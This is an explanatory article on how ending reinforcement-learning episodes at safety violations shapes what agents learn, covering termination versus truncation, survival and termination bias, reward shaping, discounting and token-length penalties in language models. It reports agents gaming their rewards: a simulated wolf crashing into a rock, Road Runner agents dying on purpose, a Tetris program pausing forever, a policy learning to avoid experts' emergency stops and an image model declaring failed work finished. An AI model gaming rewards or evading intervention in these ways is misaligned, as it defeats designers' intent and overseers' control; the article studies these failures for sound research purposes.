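# Ending Episodes at Safety Violations and What It Teaches Reinforcement Learning Agents

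## What does it mean for an episode to end?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, simulated animals and walking robots. Training is usually divided into episodes. In each one, the agent starts from some initial situation and acts until something ends the episode, and then a new one begins. Many designers end the episode early when the agent does something unsafe, such as toppling a robot or driving a joint past its limit. This affects what the agent learns, because the learning rule works with sums of reward, and an episode adds nothing to the sum after it ends.

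For example, a wheeled robot might have to cross a room to reach a door. The floor is a grid of squares, and the door is four squares east of the start. An open stairwell lies just south of the direct route. Two of the route's four moves run along the stairwell's edge, where the floor is slippery, and on each of them the robot has a 5 percent chance of sliding in. It can also go one square north, four east and one south, which takes six moves but carries no risk.

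### Rewards, policies and values

The state is the situation the agent is in, which here is the square the robot occupies. An action is one of the moves available to it. After every action the agent receives a number called a reward, which in this example is 10 for reaching the door and 0 for every other move, including the slide into the stairwell. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, actions, rewards and probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. For example, the chance of sliding is 5 percent no matter how the robot got to the edge.

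What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, reaching the door on the fourth move is worth $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$ at the start, and reaching it on the sixth is worth 5.90. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. On the direct route, both risky moves succeed with probability $0.95^2$, about 0.90, so the starting square has a value of 6.58 if the robot goes direct and 5.90 if it takes the detour. The optimal policy, the one with the highest value, is therefore to go direct, even though the robot falls down the stairs in almost one run out of ten. This follows from the designer's choice of rewards, which makes a fall no worse than missing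 the door.

### One step of learning

The robot does not know these values at the outset. In the simplest methods it keeps an estimate $V(s)$ for each square and corrects the estimate after every move:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,y - V(s)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $y$ is the target, a fresh guess at what the square is worth. The target takes one of two forms, where $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ the state just reached:

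$$y = r + \gamma V(s') \quad \text{on an ordinary step}$$

$$y = r \quad \text{on a terminal step}$$

The first formula uses one estimate to improve another, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose all estimates start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first time the robot rolls through the door, the target is 10, and the estimate for the square beside the door rises from 0 to 5. On the next run, the robot arrives at that square from its western neighbour. The reward is 0, the target is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and the neighbour's estimate rises to 2.25. With more runs, the reward at the door raises the estimates of squares further back towards the start. When the robot slides into the stairwell, the target is 0, so the estimate for the edge square drops towards 0. Many algorithms keep a value for each pair of state and action instead of each state, but they switch between the same two formulas.

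An update includes the continuation value, $V(s')$, on an ordinary step but not on a terminal one. Everything below about endings depends on this difference.

### Termination, truncation and reset

The second formula does not apply every time an episode stops. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used library of training environments that reports two kinds of ending separately. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached and typically marks success or failure at the task, such as when the robot is through the door or down the stairs. Truncation is a cutoff from outside the task. If the designer stops every run after 50 moves to keep training varied, a robot standing beside the door at move 50 was still about to earn 10. The cutoff doesn't change the value of the robot's square, so the learner should still bootstrap from it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement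 Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) gives this rule. A learner that treats the timeout as a failure will get its values wrong.

Reaching a time limit can be either a termination or a truncation. If the door locks after 50 moves, the deadline is part of the task, and reaching it is a termination. In that case, the agent's observations must include the time remaining, according to *Handling Time Limits*, a guide from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish terminates the episode, the best policy may cross the line in a way that would cause a crash a moment later. If the finish truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

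A safety stop can be a termination or a truncation. The same guide counts a robot falling down as a termination and a robot going out of bounds as a truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* treats going out of bounds as a truncation because the boundary is a physical restriction, not part of the task. A designer might also draw a virtual fence around a stairwell and stop the run whenever the robot crosses it. What the robot learns from that stop depends on how it is coded. If the crossing is a termination, its target is zero, but if it is a truncation, its target depends on the estimated value of the square beyond the fence. The robot never gets to move from that square, so experience never corrects the estimate. In practice, it isn't always clear which one applies. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a system in which coding agents improve the policies of real robots,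 breaking a safety limit triggers an immediate task failure and an automated reset, which the system's description calls a source of "termination or truncation".

A reset puts the environment back into a starting state. It often follows a termination, but each can happen without the other. In the Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, a small grid game, stepping off the cliff loses the player 100 points and returns them to the start, but the episode continues until the player reaches the goal, so the learner still counts the penalty for every later step. The reverse happens in *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022), where a robot practises in short stretches that work like episodes, 20 steps long in one real-world task, while an outside reset comes only every 400 steps.

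In software, a reset takes almost no effort and usually happens automatically. When it does, the observation the program gets back at the end of an episode already belongs to the next one. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a software library, stores the finished episode's last observation separately so that the learner can still bootstrap from it after a truncation. *Leave no Trace* (2017) notes that resetting a real machine requires a hard-coded routine or a person to put the robot back by hand.

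### The zero after the end

The terminal formula, $y = r$, leaves out future rewards. This can be described without a special case by treating the agent as entering an absorbing state after termination, which it never leaves and in which every reward is zero. The infinite sum that defines the return then covers both tasks that end and tasks that do not. Pardo et al. and Towers et al. both present the convention this way.

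The reward in an absorbing state is zero by convention, not mathematical necessity. If the state gave a reward of $r_{\text{end}}$ on every step, its value would be $r_{\text{end}}/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose the state at the bottom of the stairs gives −1 per step forever, to represent repairs and lost work, while the state behind the door still gives 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bottom of the stairs then has a value of −10 instead of 0. The value of the direct route drops from 6.58 to 5.83, just below the detour's 5.90, so the optimal policy switches to the detour even though the room, the robot and the risk of sliding haven't changed.

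The learner, however, treats the zero as a fact. If it overrates an ordinary square, later visits will lower the estimate, because the robot continues from there and collects real rewards. Nothing comes after a termination, so no experience can correct the value the designer put there. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, points out that the value after termination has to be assumed, and that common software libraries assume zero as the uninformative choice. Zero is uninformative only if rewards average zero, which they seldom do. Whether it makes an ending attractive or unattractive depends on what the agent would have earned by continuing. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, observe that algorithms that learn from demonstrations often make this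 assumption implicitly, and they propose learning the absorbing state's reward from the data instead.

### Costs and constraints

One way to keep the robot off the stairs is to change its rewards. Another is to count danger separately. A cost is a second number that the environment hands out alongside the reward, and a violation is a step on which the agent breaks a stated safety constraint. In a constrained MDP the agent maximises reward while its expected total cost stays under a limit $C$. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, write it for episodes of $H$ steps as

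$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\Big] \le C$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. Give the slide into the stairwell a cost of 1. The direct route has an expected cost of about 0.10 and the detour a cost of 0, so a limit of zero forces the detour. A limit of 0.05 has a less obvious result. The constraint applies to an average, and a policy that picks its route at random can still send the robot along the edge in about half its runs.

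A safety violation does not have to end the episode. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses a standard benchmark in which simulated robots run and incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed threshold, with a limit of 25 per episode. The rules on speeding and falling are both there for safety, but a speeding robot keeps running and earning reward, while a fall ends the episode and cuts off future reward.

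### Why designers stop at a violation

Ending episodes early is appealing largely because it avoids collecting data of little use. A robot at the bottom of a stairwell can keep producing data for as long as the program runs, but hardly any of it helps the robot learn to cross the room. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to reproduce example movements, notes that without early endings, fallen characters struggling on the ground dominate the early data, and the neural network uses much of its capacity to model them. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) ends episodes for the same reason when a simulated rat or fruit fly strays too far from the movement it is meant to copy. Sun and colleagues add that an ideal policy never breaks the constraint, so the agent doesn't need to learn how to carry on afterwards. This argument is persuasive for a fall down the stairs, but less so for a mishap from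 which a deployed robot would have to recover.

On physical machines, ending an episode can also protect the equipment. The device in *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024), a cart that balances a pole, shuts itself down when the cart passes a position limit and then waits for a person to reset it. The experimenters wanted training to run unattended, so they added a safeguard that steered the cart back to the centre before it reached the limit. Endings in training can also protect hardware indirectly, by shaping the policy that will later run on it. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) describes a bicycle robot that drives and jumps. Its training episodes end if a wheel lands too fast, mechanical power exceeds a set limit or a joint reaches the end of its range. Strict limits can stall learning, so the designers began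 with loose ones and tightened them as the policy improved.

The remaining reason to end an episode early is to discourage the behaviour that triggered the ending. *Creating a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robotic Goalkeeper with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ends the episode when the four-legged robot falls or a leg hits another part of its body, so the robot gets zero reward for all later steps. The paper reports that this made training faster and movement more precise. *DeepMimic* also treats early ending as a way of shaping the reward. Ending early saves data and spares the hardware whatever the sign of the rewards, but it discourages the behaviour only if the agent would have earned positive total reward by continuing.

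### What is optimal, what training finds, and what an agent wants

If a reward function favours the direct route, the optimal policy takes that route, but a trained agent may not. The robot may try the detour early, reach the door, and seldom explore the edge again. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on a small driving task in which a car stuck in a queue can wait or try to overtake, at the risk of a collision that ends the episode. The standard version of PPO, a popular learning algorithm, learned various suboptimal mixtures of waiting and overtaking, depending on the run's random seed, even though the rewards were identical. These agents could not see how much time remained, so they could not learn the best policy, but that does not explain why they differed from one another.

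People also say that a trained robot wants to avoid the stairs, or even that it is afraid of them. This is a claim about what produces the behaviour, and neither the reward function nor a good safety record establishes it. Suppose our robot has learned the detour and always follows it. Its policy is a table that lists a move for each square, with no entry for stairs. In a room where the stairwell lies north of the direct route, the same robot will follow the detour into the stairwell.

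## When does ending an episode pay more than continuing?

An agent can often end an episode by its own actions. The robot can roll through the door, for instance, or drive down the stairs. Suppose that in some state $s$ it can terminate at once for a terminal reward $R_{\text{end}}$. The learner counts nothing after a termination, so this choice is worth exactly $R_{\text{end}}$. The alternative is worth the continuation value $C(s)$, the return the agent can expect if it keeps the episode going and acts as well as possible from there. The optimal value of the state is the larger of the two:

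$$V^*(s) = \max\{R_{\text{end}},\ C(s)\}$$

An optimal policy therefore ends the episode whenever $R_{\text{end}} > C(s)$. Whether the designer considers the ending a success or an accident affects the policy only through the value chosen for $R_{\text{end}}$.

The same comparison applies when a move only risks a fall, which is more common for robots than choosing to fall. If a move ends the episode with probability $p$ and otherwise leads to a continuation worth $C$, its value is $pR_{\text{end}} + (1-p)C$, where $R_{\text{end}}$ is the terminal reward. Increasing $p$ lowers this value if $C > R_{\text{end}}$ and raises it if $C < R_{\text{end}}$.

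The continuation value is easy to calculate when each of the next $N$ steps gives the same reward $r$:

$$C = r + \gamma r + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} r = r\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

The fraction is always positive, so $C$ has the same sign as $r$. If the terminal reward is zero, the agent therefore does better by continuing when $r$ is positive and by ending the episode when $r$ is negative. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks based on this fact. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The best policy never enters the third state when every reward is +1, and enters it as soon as it can when every reward is −1.

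A program that decides when its work is finished must also choose between stopping and continuing. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that repeatedly corrects its own images learned to declare failed images finished after a change in the rewards made stopping worthwhile at 50 percent confidence.

### A long corridor

Now put the robot at one end of a corridor, with the door 100 moves away and an open stairwell right beside it. The designer wants it to hurry, so every move along the corridor gives −0.1. The move through the door gives an extra 10, and driving into the stairwell gives −1 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going to the door is worth

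$$C = -0.1 \times \frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99} + 0.99^{99} \times 10 \approx -6.34 + 3.70 = -2.64$$

Crashing immediately is worth −1, so the optimal policy is to drive down the stairs.

A designer who adds up the rewards without discounting could easily miss this. The penalties for a hundred moves total −10 and the reward at the door is 10, so the sum is 0, which is better than −1. But the door's reward comes entirely at the end, where discounting removes 63 percent of it, while the penalties are spread over the whole trip and lose only 37 percent. If the door were 79 moves away or closer, continuing would be the better choice, so a designer who tested these rewards in a short corridor would not notice the problem.

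One remedy is a bigger reward at the door. Calling it $G$, continuing beats crashing when

$$-6.34 + 0.3697\,G > -1$$

which requires $G$ to be more than about 14.4. A crash penalty larger than 2.64 would also reverse the choice.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Another remedy is to add the same amount to every reward. With the door reward back at 10, adding 0.1 means that an ordinary move gives 0, the move through the door gives 10 and the crash gives −0.9. Continuing is then worth $0.99^{99} \times 10$, or 3.70, so the optimal policy is to go to the door. The differences between individual rewards haven't changed, but an agent that goes to the door receives the extra 0.1 a hundred times, which is worth 6.34 after discounting, while an agent that crashes receives it once. Adding 0.027 would be enough to reverse the choice.

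In general, adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the return of an episode of $T$ steps by

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

If the agent's actions affect $T$, adding a positive constant to every reward favours policies with long episodes, and adding a negative one favours policies with short episodes. If the task never ends, every policy gains the same $c/(1-\gamma)$, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking also stays the same if all episodes have the same fixed length. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking in any of these cases, because it scales every policy's return by the same factor. A programmer who hopes to make learning steadier can safely subtract the average reward from every reward in a task that never ends, but doing so in the corridor may change the best policy.

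The difference comes from the absorbing state, where rewards stay at zero while all the others go up. Suppose the absorbing state also gives 0.1 on every step. This adds a total of $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$ to the final step of the episode, including that step's own 0.1. The crash is then worth 9 and the trip to the door is worth 7.36. Both values are exactly 10 higher than under the original rewards, so crashing is again the better choice.

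### Survival bias and termination bias

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, name the two ways this can go wrong. Survival bias is a tendency to prolong episodes because the rewards still to come are positive. Termination bias is a tendency to end them because the rewards still to come are negative, as in the original corridor. "Bias" here means a departure from what the designer wanted, and the policy may still be optimal under the rewards the designer wrote.

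Their calculation for survival bias starts with a route on which every correct move gives a positive reward $R$, wrong moves give 0, and the last correct move ends the episode. One step before the end, the agent can finish and collect $R$. It can also make a wrong move, then a correct one to get back, and repeat this forever, which is worth

$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma^2}$$

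Looping is worth more than finishing for any $\gamma$ above about 0.618, regardless of $R$ or the length of the route. At $\gamma = 0.99$, looping is worth almost 50 times as much.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a policy similarly learned to avoid an expert's emergency stops because they ended the episode, even though the experimenters did not penalize the stops.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

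Designers often add rewards along the way to help an agent find a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. Early attempts often went wrong, because an agent that got a bonus for reaching some area could collect it again and again by leaving and coming back. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of shaping avoids this. The designer picks a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that might measure how close it is to the door, and adds

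$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Moving towards the door then tends to earn a bonus, and moving away takes it back.

For tasks that end, the guarantee needs a further condition, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives by adding up the extra rewards over an episode of $N$ steps. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends, so the shaped return is

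$$G' = G + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The last term depends only on the starting state, so it cannot affect which policy is best. The middle term depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent can influence both. In Grześ's example, one terminal state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while a second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are $100 + 10\gamma$ for the first and $1000\gamma$ for the second. The second is higher for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1, even though that state's original reward is 0.

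Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode terminates solves this by removing the middle term. The shaping reward on the final step then subtracts whatever potential the agent had built up. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, but this only moves the problem back one state, leaving $\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})$ in the sum.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant $c$ to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. For the corridor, this potential is −10. If the potential is zero at terminal states, as Grześ requires, the final step of an episode gets an extra +10 instead of +0.1. A reward of 0.1 in the absorbing state gave the same correction. A plain shift can change the best policy because it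 leaves this correction out.

Grześ applies the zero-potential rule to every state where an episode stops, including at a time limit. The rule is necessary there if the learner treats the time limit as a termination. If the learner instead bootstraps from the last state, the leftover term cancels without the rule, because shaping lowers each state's value by its potential.

Reward shaping can also simplify the decision to stop. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) studies programs that choose when to stop gathering data and give an answer. It reshapes the rewards so that stopping is always worth zero. The program then needs to learn only the value of continuing, and it stops when that value is no longer positive.

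### Discounting as a chance of ending

Discounting can represent the risk that an episode will end. Suppose the agent maximises the expected undiscounted sum of its rewards, but after every step the episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the agent does. The agent collects the reward on step $k$ only if the episode lasts that long, which has probability $\gamma^{k-1}$. The expected sum therefore equals the expected discounted return. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give engine failure and a person shutting down a robot as examples of such endings.

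*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) chooses the discount factor $\gamma$ for industrial equipment by treating it as the probability that the process continues for another step. If a controller acts once an hour and the process has a 70 percent chance of lasting 20 years, $\gamma$ is about 0.999998. The chance of ending can also vary from step to step. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023), each step's reward is weighted by the probability that the episode is still running at that step.

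In the corridor, a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a 1 percent chance of the episode ending after each move. The robot has a 37 percent chance of reaching its hundredth move, so the reward of 10 at the door is worth 3.70. This also explains why the direct route past the stairwell was optimal in the first example, where the discount factor was 0.9. The detour avoids two 5 percent risks of falling, but each of its two extra moves is equivalent to a 10 percent risk of the episode ending. The two routes are equally good at $\gamma = 0.95$, and above that the detour is better. Without discounting, the detour is worth 10 and the direct route about 9.03.

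*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves a general version of this result for agents whose only reward is for completing a task. If every episode has the same length and the reward comes at the end, discounting reduces all returns by the same factor and does not affect which policy is best. If episodes stop as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, discounting favours early success, and maximising the return is no longer the same as maximising the chance of success. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes the discrepancy. When the reward is a penalty, discounting favours delay. If the only reward is −1 for a fall, postponing the fall by 100 moves at $\gamma = 0.99$ shrinks the discounted penalty to −0.37.

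Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a fixed discount factor may misrepresent endings that depend on the agent's state or actions. If the chance of ending is 1 percent after every move, a robot has a reason to hurry but cannot lower that chance. If the episode instead ends at a stairwell, the robot can avoid the ending by taking a route away from it.

### Before the agent has found the door

The inequality describes optimal policies, but a learner's policy may be far from optimal. Raising the door's reward to 20 makes continuing worth 1.05, so the optimal policy is to cross the corridor. But a robot that has never reached the door has received only −0.1 for each move and −1 for crashing. The discounted total for wandering is already slightly below −1 after 11 moves, and it approaches −10 if the robot wanders forever. Crashing therefore looks like the best option, and it would even if the door's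 reward were 20,000. Once the robot crashes at the start of most episodes, it will rarely get far enough to reach the door.

Finding the door once may not help much. If the robot takes 300 moves to get there, its return is about −8.5, far worse than crashing. A learner's estimate of the value of continuing reflects how well it currently performs, so continuing can look bad simply because the robot is not yet good at reaching the door.

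The robot's initial estimates also matter. If they are all zero, the target is −0.1 for a first ordinary move and −1 for a first crash, so the robot has reason to avoid the stairs until repeated penalties have lowered its estimates for the corridor. Suppose we add 0.1 to the rewards, with the correction that adds 10 at every termination. The optimal policy is still to go to the door, but the target is now 0 for a first ordinary move and 9 for a first crash, so after a single fall the stairs look like by far the best option. Müller and Kudenko warn that shifting the potential by a constant can have this side effect. Depending on the sign of the shift, a learner may concentrate on reaching any terminal state it has found, or avoid all of them, including the goal.

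## What do agents learn from step penalties and survival bonuses in practice?

Trained agents have made both mistakes that the corridor example predicts. Some end their episodes early to escape a penalty on every step, and others stand still to keep collecting a bonus. The evidence ranges from a viral news story to controlled experiments. In several cases, the rewards favoured the intended behaviour, but the agent got stuck in the mistaken one before finding anything better.

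### Ending the episode to escape a penalty

The corridor has the same rewards as a game described in *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI. In the game, a simulated wolf gets 10 points for catching a sheep, loses 1 for running into a rock and loses 0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to run into the rock, which killed it and stopped the time penalty. The game became famous on Chinese social media, and many people online saw their own burnout in the wolf.

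A crash carries the same penalty as ten seconds of delay. Without discounting, catching a sheep after $T$ seconds is worth $10 - 0.1T$, which beats crashing for any $T$ below 110, so a skilled wolf should hunt. An unskilled wolf may do better by crashing. If a chase lasts 20 seconds and succeeds with probability $p$, it is worth $10p - 2$ on average, which beats crashing only when $p$ is above 0.1.

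The designer, who goes by Sdust, blamed the behaviour on too little training, and with more iterations the wolf learned to catch sheep. This fits the calculation, since crashing was the better option only while the wolf hunted badly. The story is weak evidence, though, because it reached the newsletter through a news article, it includes no learning curves or number of runs, and the designers may have changed other things between the early training and the later success. The crash does seem to have been a true termination, because the time penalty stopped with it.

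*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) shows the same trap in a simple task where a motor has to keep a pendulum upright. The motor's torque is the pendulum's angle multiplied by a single number, $\theta$, so a plot over all values of $\theta$ covers every available policy. The penalty at each step is the square of the angle plus the square of the torque. The best value of $\theta$ is about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright. A second, worse optimum lies near 0, where the motor does almost nothing and the pendulum hangs down. A learner that improves its policy by small changes can get stuck there.

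The experimenters then ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians, or about 115 degrees. This removed the hanging policy, because the pendulum could no longer reach the bottom. But it created a new false optimum at $\theta = 0.5$, where the motor pushes the pendulum over and ends the episode before more costs build up. Balancing was still the best policy, since a balanced pendulum costs almost nothing, but a learner that started near 0.5 could settle on falling. This is the clearest demonstration of termination bias under hand-set rewards, though it is limited by using a policy with only one parameter, whereas a neural network has thousands or millions.

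In practice, the first sign of the problem may be a learning curve that looks like progress. *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes a simulated robot dog whose reward rose from very low to around zero while its average episode length fell almost to nothing. As soon as it appeared, the robot thrashed its legs, touched the ground and triggered a reset. An agent that learns to escape penalties would produce these curves, but so might a faulty model of the robot, and the cause is unclear from the post.

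### Dying without ending the game

An agent can also learn to die when there is no step penalty and death does not end the episode. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that earns points for eating seed and for knocking out the coyote chasing it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that let themselves be killed at a precise moment on the first level, which sends the bird back to repeat part of that level. The second level takes a long time to master, so an agent that is still bad at it earns more by replaying the first.

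The bird loses a life, but the game continues. If the designer coded every lost life as a termination, the learner would gain nothing from the replay. The observation is fairly solid, because Saunders and colleagues cite earlier work that found the exploit, and their own agents found new versions of it when the researchers tried to block it. They regard it as a local optimum, meaning a policy that beats all similar policies but is not the best overall, and add that a human player would never get stuck in it.

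When an agent has a fixed amount of time, penalties can make it put off moving. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trains a legged robot to reach a target before time runs out. The robot receives its main reward at the end of the episode and receives penalties throughout, which are larger when it walks. Because discounting shrinks later penalties, the robot gets a higher return by standing still at first and rushing to the target at the end.

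The same paper warns that policies can jump or lean towards the target at the last moment unless the task reward is designed to prevent it. As in the race that terminates at the finish line, the episode ends just before the crash that a real robot would suffer.

### Standing still to collect a bonus

Many simulated walkers receive a survival bonus, a constant reward for every step on which they have not fallen. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) examined its effect in a popular set of walking tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In one of them, Humanoid, the bonus is 5 points per step, so a humanoid that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. If it topples forwards at the very end, it earns slightly more than 5,000.

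These numbers also affect how researchers judge success. Other groups had measured how quickly their algorithms reached 2,500 or 5,280 points on Humanoid. Mania and colleagues argue that reaching such thresholds is weak evidence of walking, and they used 6,000 instead.

Their own algorithm makes small random changes to a policy, runs whole episodes with each changed version and moves the policy towards the changes that scored better. With the bonus in place, it found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. To discover walking, the search has to try policies that stumble, and these score badly at first. A humanoid that falls after 50 steps collects 250 points of bonus instead of the 5,000 it would get for standing still, and the reward for moving forwards before it falls is too small to make up the difference.

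The experimenters then subtracted the bonus during training but kept it when they tested the finished policies. The best policies averaged more than 11,500 points on Humanoid under the original rewards. Standing still earned less than half as much, so the original rewards favoured walking, but the bonus kept the search from finding a policy that walked. The paper doesn't report how many runs ended in standing still, so it's unclear how common the failure was.

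In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step, ten times each, and scored the resulting policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked much better than the others. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forwards, as in the MuJoCo tasks. With no bonus, it fell forwards, and even a basic gait became too difficult to learn.

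The result at a bonus of 0 seems to contradict Mania and colleagues, who got good walkers by removing the bonus. The teams' different algorithms may explain this. Mania and colleagues used random search, which tests policies that always take the same action in the same state, so a policy can stand perfectly still. Reda and colleagues used TD3, which adds random noise to the agent's actions during training. The noise keeps the body moving and makes it harder to stay upright, so a bonus for staying upright may be more useful. Mania and colleagues suspected that the task designers had added the bonus for agents that act randomly. But the teams also used different simulators, and neither compared the two algorithms on the same bonus settings.

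The walker earns reward for forward speed, and it picks up speed as it topples forwards. It may fall because falling is the easiest way to move forwards, rather than because falling ends the episode, so falling forwards isn't clear evidence of termination bias either.

What an agent learns also depends on the kind of action it can take. Reda and colleagues compared policies that set the force at each joint with policies that set a target angle, which a simple controller then tries to reach. With target angles, the walker can stand by giving the same output on every step. Agents learned to do this quickly and often got stuck doing it.

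Even without a constant survival bonus, a robot can become too cautious if it earns positive reward for other things. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) trains a legged robot to follow a commanded speed over obstacles such as stepping stones and balance beams. An episode ends if the contact force on the robot's torso exceeds 1 newton. When trained from scratch, the robot tended to stop in front of the hardest obstacles, and it never crossed them with a standard reward for matching the commanded speed.

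The shape of this reward helps to explain why. In a widely used version from Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the robot earns

$$e^{-(v^* - v)^2/0.25}$$

where $v^*$ is the commanded speed and $v$ the actual speed, in metres per second. If the command is 1 metre per second, standing still earns 0.02, creeping at 0.2 earns 0.08, walking at 0.5 earns 0.37 and full speed earns 1. The first cautious steps onto a balance beam therefore gain the robot almost nothing, while a fall costs it everything it could have earned later.

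Pausing can serve the same purpose as standing still. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games by searching for button presses that increased certain numbers in the game's memory. It chose those numbers by analysing a recording of a person playing. The program played Tetris badly, and just before the pieces reached the top of the screen, it paused the game and left it paused. The pause was neither a termination nor a truncation, since the game stayed as it was. The program used neither reinforcement learning nor a survival bonus, but a reinforcement learning agent with a bonus for every step before losing would have the same incentive to pause, unless the designer removed pausing from its available actions. Murphy's program is a single example and doesn't show how often trained agents do this.

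### Length penalties in language models

A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and decides when to stop. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. Long reasoning is expensive, so some developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the number of tokens. Like the wolf, the model must then choose between continuing, which adds to the penalty, and stopping early.

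Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and every token costs $\lambda$. The model can answer now and be right with probability $q$, or write $n$ more tokens and be right with probability $p$. Writing more pays only if

$$p - q > \lambda n$$

With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.0001$ per token, using another 4,000 tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points. The best policy is therefore to keep reasoning on a problem where those tokens would raise the chance from 20 to 90 percent, but to guess at once on a harder problem where they would raise it from 5 to 30 percent. A flat penalty thus encourages premature answers on the hardest problems, even where more reasoning would make a correct answer six times as likely.

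That is only a calculation, but the image-correcting model described earlier did learn to declare failed images finished once its rewards made stopping worthwhile. The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI reported a milder effect in *Kimi k1.5* (2025). Their training method samples several answers to each question and compares their lengths. Among correct answers, the shortest gets a bonus and the longest a penalty. Wrong answers can lose reward for being long but never gain any for being short. In preliminary experiments, the length penalty still slowed learning at the start, so the team trained without it first and added it later. This is direct evidence from training a large model, but of slower learning rather than premature answers.

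A model can also learn to prefer longer answers because of how the learning rule averages over tokens. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. It then makes the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely. The original version divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length.

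If two wrong answers have the same score and are identical until one stops at 100 tokens and the other continues to 1,000, GRPO discourages stopping with a weight of 1/100 and continuing with a weight of 1/1,000. It therefore discourages stopping ten times as strongly, and the model drifts towards longer wrong answers even though no reward depends on length. For correct answers the effect is reversed, and the model drifts towards shorter ones.

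*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias, which follows directly from the formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained models with a modified algorithm that leaves out the division, and wrong answers came out much shorter than under standard GRPO. The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because the modified algorithm also stops dividing the scores by how much they vary within the group.

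### What the remedies cost

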